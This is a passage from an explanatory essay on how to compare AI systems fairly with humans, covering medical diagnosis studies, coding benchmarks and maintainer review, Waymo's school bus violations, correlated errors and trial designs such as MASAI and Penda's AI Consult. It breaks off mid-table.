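The emergency room experiment was much fairer. The researchers gave o1 and two senior physicians the same notes at three points in each patient's visit, and each could list at most five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists. The table shows the number of patients, out of 76, for whom the list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
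|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 51 | 42 | 38 |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 | 60 | 53 |

The five-diagnosis limit removed most of the advantage of writing a long list. The 67.1% still isn't the share of patients for whom the model's first guess was right, though allenlimd seems to assume it is.

To hide who had written each list, the researchers had a separate language model expand abbreviations, then put all the lists in one format. When asked to guess whether a list came from a human or an AI, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The two graders gave the same quality score to only 54% of the lists before discussing their differences.

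According to the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the researchers chose patients at random, but only from those the hospital had admitted to general medicine or intensive care. The sample therefore excluded anyone who arrived with chest pain and went home with indigestion, although much of an emergency department's work is telling such people from those who are having a heart attack.

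The graders had also read each patient's whole medical record and decided the final diagnosis before marking the lists, so they couldn't adjust it to suit either side. But that diagnosis depended on what the hospital's doctors had found and written down. If those doctors missed a disease, a list that repeated their mistake could count as correct.

The experiment used notes from nurses and doctors who had already questioned and examined the patients and recorded what seemed important, so nobody taking part saw a patient. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, says in Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models are good at combining information "that a physician curates from other sources" but not at the rest of the diagnostic process.

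The notes may also explain why the model's lead over the first physician shrank from nine patients on arrival to two on admission. The admission notes contained the treating doctors' assessment and plan, so by then the model and the physicians could all partly rely on somebody else's diagnosis. That would bring their scores together whatever their abilities. According to allenlimd, the smaller lead shows that the AI's advantage fades once there is enough information, which may also be right.

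The two physicians' scores at admission differed by seven patients, a larger gap than the one between the better physician and the model. Both physicians specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and two people are too few to show how well physicians do in general.

Brodeur and colleagues are fairly cautious themselves. They stress that they tested only text, while doctors also use images and notice how distressed a patient sounds. They warn that results on cases cleaned up by clinicians may overstate how well AI would do with messier data. They add that emergency decisions are often about who needs treatment first rather than the exact diagnosis, and call for trials with real patients. In the preprint's abstract they claimed "superhuman" abilities, but in the *Science* version they say that the model outperformed physicians. Brodeur told Digital Health Insights, in *AI vs.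 physicians* (2026), that the team was in no way suggesting AI was ready to replace physicians.

### How NOHARM grades harm

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) graded medical advice by what would happen to the patient if somebody followed it, because a diagnosis can be wrong without doing damage, or be correct but come with a dangerous treatment plan. They started with 100 real cases, ten from each of ten specialties, in which a primary care physician at Stanford had sent a written question to a specialist.

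Eight language models suggested good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case, and physicians helped reduce the suggestions to 4,249 options. Three physicians then rated each option from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or above means a doctor should recommend the option, and leaving it out is a harm of omission. A rating of 3 or below means a doctor should not recommend it, and doing so is a harm of commission. Leaving out an option rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 counts as severe harm if all three physicians agreed, and as moderate harm otherwise.

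In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue treatment with it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving her oncologist and an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent a reaction.

In the July 2026 version of the study, each model made at least one severe error in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Most of these errors were omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up. In the first version, which tested 31 older models, omissions made up 77% of severe errors. If a system had chosen options at random, 64% of its severe errors would have been omissions, so much of the imbalance comes from the options on the list. Wu and colleagues caution that the rates describe their selected cases, not how often patients are harmed in practice.

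The results also depend on the choice of test. In NOHARM, AI tools made for clinicians, which look up medical sources before answering, did better than general models. A study from NYU Langone Health found that general models did better on three other sets of clinical questions (reported in Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*).

### Why a plan to do nothing is a useful comparison

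Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser, "Do Nothing," that never recommends anything. It caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the models. It could cause harm only by omission, so 37% is the share of cases with at least one action that all three raters considered vital.

Suppose a model and a group of physicians both cause severe harm in 15% of cases. A reader who sees only those two figures knows that they are equal but not whether either is any good. If doing nothing would cause severe harm in 37%, both prevent about 60% of it:

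share of severe harm prevented = 1 − 15/37 ≈ 59%

If doing nothing would cause it in 16%, both are almost useless. By this measure, the best model in NOHARM prevented 92% and the worst 34%. The reference point also stays the same across studies that use the same cases, whereas each new group of physicians has different skills and works under different conditions.

Doing nothing is sometimes a realistic alternative, since patients may wait a long time for a specialist. But the researchers chose clinically significant cases that a physician had already found hard enough to ask about. Among ordinary patients with colds and sore backs, doing nothing would be far less dangerous, and a model that recommended a test for everybody might well be worse than doing nothing.

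### What the physicians scored

In the first version of NOHARM, ten internists answered 30 of the cases. Unlike the doctors in Microsoft's test, they could search the web and consult reference works. Whether AI was safer than the internists depended on the model. On a safety score that weighted errors by severity, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the internists and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower.

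The newer version includes a randomised study of 101 practising generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with a chat assistant based on GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers varied the order so that practice or tiredness wouldn't favour one condition. Physicians and models received nearly identical instructions, and the same automatic grader marked all the plans.

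The study's main measure was an F1 score, which combines precision with recall. Precision is the share of someone's recommendations that the raters considered appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the person recommended. Both give more weight to actions with severe consequences:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A physician whose short plan has 90% precision and 40% recall gets an F1 score of 55%, while a model with 75% on both gets 75%. Unlike the weight-loss question in the o1 study, the F1 score penalises bad suggestions, but a brief answer still scores poorly. Because F1 doesn't measure how often severe harm occurs, the physicians' results can't be compared with the severe-harm rates of 2.9% for the models and 37% for doing nothing.

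Physicians wrote significantly better plans when they had access to AI, although many barely used it. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out its good suggestions. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the assistant did, because each had included some things the other missed.

NOHARM comes close to scoring physicians and models the same way, but language models drafted the answer options that human specialists then rated to produce the ground truth. A good idea that no model had suggested might therefore be missing from the list, and a physician who proposed it would get no credit. The grader was also a language model, and it often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. This could lower the scores of physicians who write tersely for colleagues.

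Wu and colleagues found that the grader agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with one another. Graders from other companies also ranked OpenAI's models highest, so the grader is unlikely to be favouring some models over others, but it could still be biased towards the way models write in general. The researchers could test for this bias by having blinded specialists mark a sample of human and model plans without using the list.

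### Why passing the tests isn't enough

Programming seems easier to score because a computer can run the code. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, contains 500 problems that programmers reported and fixed in public software projects. The AI gets the old code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch (a proposed change). According to Epoch AI, the benchmark then runs one set of tests that should pass only once the problem is solved, and another that should pass both before and after the patch, to check that nothing else has broken.

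The original programmers' patches all pass because the benchmark's makers selected problems that had a working human fix and tests to check it. The human score of 100% therefore results from that selection and doesn't measure how often programmers succeed. Those programmers also had to satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and the AI doesn't. A patch can pass every test and still be too badly written for any maintainer to want it.

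The tests can also fail correct code or pass incorrect code. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports auditing the 731 tasks in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and estimates that about 30% were broken. Some tests failed correct code because they demanded details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked too little and let incomplete fixes through. OpenAI suggests that the strict tests were too narrow because programmers had written them to check one particular change, not every possible solution.

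The best models passed 80.3% of those tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, at least 10% must have been both broken and passed (80.3 + 30 − 100 = 10.3). A model might pass a broken task honestly, by a lucky guess, or because it had seen the original fix, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### When maintainers judged the patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes an attempt to have the same people grade human and AI code. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch that a programmer submits for review.) Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 problems, mixed with 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people but not which ones. They decided whether to accept each patch as they would in their normal work, except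 that they ignored missing tests. This exception favoured the AI.

The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%), rejecting 15 that their own projects had already accepted. Most of these 15 can't have been bad, since the maintainers judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to acceptance. Reviewers differ in taste, standards change, and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks.

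Without the human patches for comparison, a reader would have blamed the AI for every rejection. The AI patches' acceptance rate was on average 35 percentage points below their automatic test score. METR then divided each acceptance rate by 0.68, the rate for human patches, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. This reduced the gap to 24 points, which means that nearly a third of the original gap came from how strict the reviewers were with everyone. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The maintainers' reasons ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

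The adjustment assumes that reviewers never accept a patch they should reject. If they accept a share f of such patches, and m is the share of AI patches that are really good enough, then:

acceptance rate = 0.68m + f(1 − m)

With an acceptance rate of 34%, m is 50% if f is zero but only 41% if f is 10%. The researchers couldn't estimate f from the 47 human patches because all of them had been good enough for their projects. They would have needed to add some human patches that the projects had originally rejected.

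Blinding was also imperfect, because a maintainer might remember an old patch or recognise an AI's style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the percentages are out of date. Newer models may write tidier code, but a high score on the automatic tests wouldn't be evidence of that.

METR doesn't present the study as an equal contest between people and AI. The models had one attempt, while the human patches were finished versions, and programmers can usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. It would be fairer to give both sides new problems, send their first drafts to the same blinded maintainers, and let both revise until the maintainers accept the patch or time runs out. The researchers propose a similar future study comparing how long people and AI agents take to finish a patch.

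## Finding the failures that a favourable average hides

A system can fail less often than people on average and still be worse in ways that matter. It may make mistakes that competent people rarely make, or move harm from one group of people to another. Thousands of copies of it may fail at once. The system may also do so much more work than people did that the total number of failures rises even though each task is less likely to fail.

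### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and drivers must stop and wait until both signals are off. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove past a bus with its signals on, and NHTSA began an investigation in October. The news led Austin's school district to review footage from its own bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Its bus drivers hadn't reported any Waymo cars, but the footage showed many violations. The district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Atlanta's schools recorded six. In Austin, one car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

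Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall in December. No car had hit anybody, so the violations don't appear in Waymo's crash rates, which are far lower than the average driver's.

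The fix didn't end the problem. The district counted five more violations between 5 and 20 November, though some of those cars may not have had the new software yet. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and then recorded two or three more violations. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, also doubts Waymo's explanation, because in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down.

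A violation on 12 January had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a message asking a human assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the robotaxi did. In this case, both the assistant and the human drivers failed too.

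In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The NTSB's investigation has so far produced only preliminary facts. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car is unlikely to get a citation where buses have no cameras.

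Other recalls also involve situations that most drivers would find easy. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, it recalled 4,488 because cars had entered closed freeway lanes or hadn't stayed stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

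### How often people pass school buses

Human drivers in the United States break this law about 38.4 million times a year, according to a survey reported by School Bus Fleet (2026). In Austin, cameras on the school district's 519 buses have recorded more than 7,000 violations. Waymo accounts for 24 of them, or about 0.3%.

But Waymo had only about 200 cars in the city. Koopman divides 24 by 200 to get 12%, and compares this with roughly 1% for human drivers. An opinion piece in School Transportation News gives one in four for Waymo's vehicles and one in 263 for ordinary ones, a ratio of about 65. Both comparisons are per vehicle, which is unfair to robotaxis because they drive all day. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week. With 3,067 cars, that is about 650 miles per car each week, or 34,000 a year, nearly three times as far as a private car that covers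 12,000. Adjusting for distance reduces the ratios from 12 and 65 to about 4 and 23, so Waymo's cars still do worse than people.

Even violations per mile is a poor measure, because a robotaxi on busy streets may meet more buses per mile. The proper rate is violations per encounter with a stopped bus. According to Education Week (2026), Waymo says its cars handle thousands of these encounters a week and do better than people. Checking this requires the same rate for human drivers, which the surveys don't provide because they count the drivers who pass a bus but not those who stop.

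The surveys also vary a lot. In TexEdNews' *Survey*, 8,007 Texas bus drivers saw 10,440 illegal passes in one day in 2023, or 1.3 each. OSPI's *School Buses Are Back* (2026) gives 960 passes for 3,419 drivers in Washington State, or about 0.3 each. Austin's cameras recorded a much lower rate, about 0.07 violations per bus per day if the 7,000 violations cover a 180-day school year, or about 0.15 if they cover half a year.

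One reason may be that the camera company's staff discard doubtful footage before the police see it, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains. Comparing Waymo's citations with the passes that bus drivers report could therefore make people look roughly ten times worse than a comparison using the same cameras. Austin could get a much better answer by counting every vehicle that met a stopped bus in a few weeks of footage, including those that waited.

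### Whether a good average excuses the violations

Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend its service while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its software fixes sufficient. Waymo told a local television station that its cars have "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than human drivers.

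Koopman replies that a good record doesn't entitle anyone to break the law. A driver with dozens of school bus tickets couldn't get them cancelled by pointing out that no child had been hit yet. He argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe in any specific situation as a careful and competent human would be. If it can't handle stopped school buses, Waymo should remove them from the car's operating domain until it can.

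One of Koopman's readers objected that nearly everyone commits ten or more traffic violations a day. The reader asked whether automated cars are a worthwhile trade if they are worse in a few rare situations but prevent many deaths overall. Koopman answered that it will take years to learn the overall effect on safety, and that until then society will insist on judging robotaxis incident by incident. The second point is a prediction about public opinion and doesn't show that the trade is bad.

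Koopman also argues that people learn from their tickets, since about 98% of drivers ticketed in Austin during the first semester didn't get a second ticket. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a semester, a driver who learned nothing from the first would still have only about a 1% chance of another. The fall in Austin's violations, from 10,000–12,000 a year before the cameras to a little over 7,000, is better evidence that tickets work, though the district presumably counted violations differently then.

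The reader's argument has some force against a complete suspension. Austin asked Waymo to stop for about eight hours each school day. If the 200 cars spread their driving evenly over the week, they would cover about 32,000 miles a week in those hours. Waymo's figures for all its cities imply that its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than average drivers. Suspending the service might therefore cause one extra injury crash every ten weeks, if average drivers drove those miles instead. This is hard to weigh against the violations without knowing how often an illegal pass injures a child.

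Waymo could address the violations without suspending the service. Koopman suggests that the cars could avoid bus stops at their scheduled times, or treat every stopped school bus as though children were getting on or off. Either would keep most of the benefit that Waymo claims for its cars. A fleet's overall advantage is a good reason to keep it on the road, but the company should still work around the faults it can.

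### Harm that moves to different people

Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure eight car occupants and two pedestrians a month, while robotaxis making the same trips would seriously injure two occupants and four pedestrians. Total serious injuries fall from ten to six, but injuries to pedestrians double. Unlike the passengers who benefit, the pedestrians did not choose to use robotaxis.

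Waymo's pedestrian figure suggests that its cars aren't shifting harm onto pedestrians in general. But that figure is also an average, and children getting off a school bus are a small part of it.

Crash statistics leave out some of the people affected, such as patients who wait longer for treatment because a self-driving car blocks an ambulance. The Texas Tribune (2026) covered one such blockage after a shooting in Austin. The city has logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including collisions, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police directions. The log is probably incomplete, since it contains two collisions for 2024 and federal data show up to about two dozen.

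Human drivers block ambulances too, so 230 problems don't show that robotaxis are worse. A comparison would require emergency services to record the delays that human drivers and robotaxis each cause, and how long they last.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 doctors read 100,000 scans in a day, 100 each, and miss a disease in 1% of them. That makes 1,000 misses on average. If the misses are independent, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is:

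√(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 31

The total will be between 900 and 1,100 on nearly every day. Now suppose one model reads all the scans, and each day it has a 1% chance of missing all 100,000 cases but otherwise works perfectly. The average is still 1,000 misses a day.

Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Let n be the number of cases, p the miss rate and ρ the correlation between misses on any two cases, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that the system misses either all of the cases or none. Then:

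standard deviation = √(np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

| Correlation ρ | Average misses | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 995 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 9,950 |

A correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice in a small study, makes the daily total vary about 32 times as much. A hospital might cope with 1,000 misses spread over many departments but not with 100,000 at once. A short trial can also miss the problem. If a hospital tried the all-or-nothing model for 50 days, it would have a 61% chance of seeing no bad day and measuring a miss rate of zero.

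Correlated errors also make second opinions less useful. If two readers each miss 1% of cases independently, both will miss about one case in 10,000. But a second copy of the same model may repeat the first copy's mistakes.

Waymo's recall is evidence that copies of the same software can get worse together. One release put the same fault in 3,067 cars, whereas no single event makes thousands of human drivers forget the rule about school buses. Yet Waymo knew of only 12 citations from the faulty software over about seven weeks, when its fleet probably encountered thousands of stopped buses. The release raised the risk in every car at once, but whether a car failed at a particular bus still depended on the scene, so the correlation between individual encounters was well below 1.

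Different models can share mistakes too, because they learn from much of the same material. In the security benchmark by Wu and colleagues, several models reproduced old vulnerabilities from memory. This shows how shared errors can arise but not how common they are. An evaluator could measure that by giving several models the same cases and comparing the rate at which they fail on the same case with the rate expected if their failures were independent.

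Human errors aren't fully independent either. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and one of the five human drivers who passed the bus on 12 January was following the robotaxi. Copies of an AI system can be corrected faster than people can, though an incomplete fix reaches every copy just as quickly. Waymo could update its whole fleet in 12 days, while retraining 1,000 doctors would take longer.

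### More work at a lower failure rate

If AI doubles the amount of work, the failure rate has to halve to keep the number of failures the same. More generally, if the amount of work grows by a factor of k, the rate must fall by a fraction of at least 1 − 1/k.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) did not rise.

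If that share had stayed the same, the number of reverts per developer would have roughly doubled. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer were only 1.4 times as high as without AI, while all pull requests were 1.8 times as high. The share of pull requests that were reverts therefore fell by about a fifth (1.4/1.8 ≈ 0.78), but the number of reverts per developer rose by 40%. A company could report the lower share as an improvement in quality even though the people who deal with faulty changes had more of them to handle.

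The 40% figure is uncertain because the immediate rise in reverts was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared developers who started using AI with colleagues in the same month. Reverts probably increased more for the company as a whole than for each developer, because total pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the share of reverts fell only slightly.

Reverts also include only the mistakes somebody noticed, and people were looking less closely. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated reviews covered most of the rest. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality but acknowledge that their measures miss outages, code that is hard to maintain and defects nobody has found.

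Developers also produced about 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, so the company may be better off despite a 40% rise in reverts. This is less obviously true of a customer who never uses the new features but depends on a service that one of the faulty changes takes down.

### What to publish beside the average

A single failure rate can't reveal any of these problems, but a company or hospital usually has the data to check for them.

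| Problem | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Failures that people rarely make | A list of AI-only failures, with causes, fixes and any repeats after a fix |
| Harm to different people | Results by type of failure and by who was harmed, including people outside the usual statistics |
| Copies failing together | Failures by day and software version, including the worst day |
| More work | Total failures and total work, as well as the rate |

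The list of AI-only failures should include dangerous behaviour that happened to cause no injury. Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known school bus event on 22 September 2025, three days before the first citation linked to the fault. If such a list had been public, Austin's schools could have checked their cameras sooner.

Each entry also needs a denominator, such as the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. If no human rate is available for comparison, the company can still publish the incident and state that the rate is missing.

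### Subgroups that look worse by chance

A defender of the AI can object that anyone who divides the results into enough groups will find one where the machine does worse. This is true. Suppose an AI and humans are equally safe in each of 20 independent subgroups. If each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing that the AI is worse, the chance of at least one such result is:

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

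Without a test for statistical significance, some subgroup will almost always look worse. For example, the 3% higher crash rate that the IIHS study found for Waymo in Austin was based on two crashes.

A common correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests, which here gives 0.125% for each. But this also hides real harm. If doctors would miss 10 cancers in a group of patients and the AI misses 20 on average, a single test at the 2.5% level would detect the difference about 70% of the time, but a corrected test would detect it only about 36% of the time. The correction reduces detection most in the smallest groups, because they have the fewest cases.

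Evaluators can avoid some false alarms by naming the important subgroups before they see the results. They should also test whether two groups differ from each other, not just whether each result is significant on its own. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code and 12% in older code, and a direct test confirmed the difference. The study found no significant difference across engineering grades, even though the gains were 27% for junior engineers and 42% for senior engineers.

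A suspicious result from a search through many subgroups is best treated as a reason to collect new data. If the first result was only luck, a second test has a 2.5% chance of finding the AI significantly worse again. Chance is a weak explanation for the school bus violations, because Austin had them on video, Waymo traced at least some of them to a particular software change, and more occurred after the fix.

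## Replacing the hypothetical human with a real control group

Researchers can sometimes count people's failures directly, using a concurrent control group, instead of imagining what a human would have done. The table lists three ways to observe people.

| Design | What researchers do | Problem it removes | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which patients, clinicians or tasks get the AI | Differences in case mix and in the people doing the work | The averages don't show which individual cases each side would have got wrong |
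| Silent trial | Run the AI on real cases as they arrive, but hide its output | Artificial cases and test conditions | Nobody acts on the output, so its effect on patients or users stays unknown |
| Staggered introduction | Start using the AI at different sites on different dates, preferably in random order | Lasting differences between sites | Other changes that a site makes at the same time |

Unlike a randomised trial, a silent trial has a person and the AI judge the same case, so researchers can sort the errors into shared, AI-only and human-only ones.

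### Running the AI without showing its output

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. One group used AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and displays a red alert if it detects a serious problem. For the other group, the tool ran in "shadow mode", which recorded the alerts but showed them to nobody.

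Staff filed five safety reports about patients whose clinicians didn't have the tool. In three of them, showing the clinician the hidden red alerts might have prevented the mistake. One of those three patients, a young adult with chest pain, died. A company that had run only a silent trial could have counted all three cases as harm that its tool would have prevented.

But staff also filed seven reports about patients whose clinicians had the tool. In three of those, the tool had issued a warning that would probably have averted or reduced the harm, but the clinician didn't see or didn't follow it. One of these patients, an infant, died early in the study, when red alerts didn't always appear. A silent trial can show what an AI would have flagged, but not whether anyone would have acted on it.

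### When nobody learns who was right

Suppose a silent AI recommends testing a patient for a heart attack, and the doctor sends the patient home. Without the test, nobody may ever find out which was right. This is the missing outcomes problem, also called the selective labels problem. People decide who gets tested or treated, so the records contain results only for the choices they made.

Scoring the AI only on tested patients would leave out those the AI would have tested but the doctor didn't. Estimating their results from similar patients who did get the test is risky too, because the doctor may have tested those patients for a reason that isn't in the notes, such as their looking grey and sweaty.

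*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposed a partial solution for bail decisions, where nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The method requires judges who differ in strictness but receive similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict one releases 80 of 100, and 12 of those 80 reoffend. An algorithm can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known, and if only 9 of them reoffended, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge while releasing just as many people.

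Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences between judges in this way in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The method can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the most lenient judge, because outcomes are still missing for people whom even that judge jailed.

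In medicine, researchers can sometimes obtain the missing result by investigating everyone whom either the human or the AI flags. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that did this in part. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and if the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This can uncover cancers that both radiologists missed. But such a conference decides which women to recall for further tests, so a flag from the AI didn't guarantee those tests. Researchers have to follow the women for years to find cancers that the conference dismissed or that the radiologists and the AI all missed.

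### Introducing the AI in stages

A hospital that compares its error rate before and after installing an AI may credit the AI with improvement that had other causes. Suppose hospital A starts using an AI in April and its radiologists' miss rate falls from 10% to 7%. Hospital B won't start until October, but its miss rate falls from 10% to 8% over the same months, perhaps because both hospitals bought better scanners. The AI then accounts for only about one of the three percentage points of improvement at hospital A.

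Researchers can repeat the comparison each time another site starts using AI. If hospital A also hired two more radiologists in April, they can't separate the effect of the hiring from that of the AI there, but that coincidence is unlikely to recur at ten sites with randomly chosen dates. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, mentions a trial in acute stroke care that used a randomised design of this kind. Without random dates, the sites or people that start early may differ from the rest. The study by He et al. of developers who adopted AI at different times has this weakness, even though it compared them with colleagues in the same month.

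### The MASAI trial of breast screening

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure. The AI gave each mammogram in its group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the mammograms at each score. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after looking at the mammogram themselves. Radiologists were told to recall women in the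 riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final result. The interval cancer counts in the table come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

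| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. These results are much stronger evidence than the laboratory studies of radiologists because the women were ordinary screening patients, the radiologists were doing their normal job, and a tissue examination determined whether a woman had cancer.

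The result for interval cancers is less clear. Lund University reports 12% fewer of them with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers planned to test only whether AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it passed. So the trial shows that radiologists can do far fewer readings without a large increase in interval cancers, but it doesn't show that AI reduced the number of these cancers.

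The AI group also had more cancers in total, with 420 found at screening or between screenings, compared with 355 in the group without AI, although random assignment should have made the groups about equally healthy. Most of the extra cancers were probably tumours that standard reading would have found at a later screening, or that would never have caused harm. Finding a tumour earlier may help the patient, but finding a harmless one (overdiagnosis) leads to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the mildest kind of early cancer, which makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely. But as Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths. Fewer cancers in the AI group at later screenings would suggest that the AI had found many of the extra ones early.

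### Why MASAI doesn't compare a machine with a person

A radiologist looked at every mammogram in both groups, so the trial can't show how the AI would have done alone. It compares two workflows, one with about 2.1 human readings per woman and one with about 1.2 readings plus the software.

The software could have helped in several ways. It sent the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists, marked places to look, and gave radiologists a risk score. The score may have mattered most. Radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, as Evans and colleagues found, and they can see from a high score that this mammogram is not like the hundreds of normal ones before it. The radiologists also knew which group they were reading, and rolled a die before each session to choose one. The trial can't separate these effects.

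A hospital considering the same workflow doesn't need to separate the effects of its parts, since it would adopt them all together. When the software failed to process 342 mammograms, they got standard reading instead, and Hernström and colleagues counted them in the AI group. That was the right choice, because a hospital that bought the system would have such failures too.

But this trial doesn't justify removing the remaining radiologist. A person with an AI may also do worse than the better of the two would alone. In the randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians scored 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez.

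### AI Consult with real patients

Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The 57 with the tool handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. Both groups were treating patients, unlike the physicians in NOHARM's randomised study.

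A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Korom and colleagues give these results for the main period, from March:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
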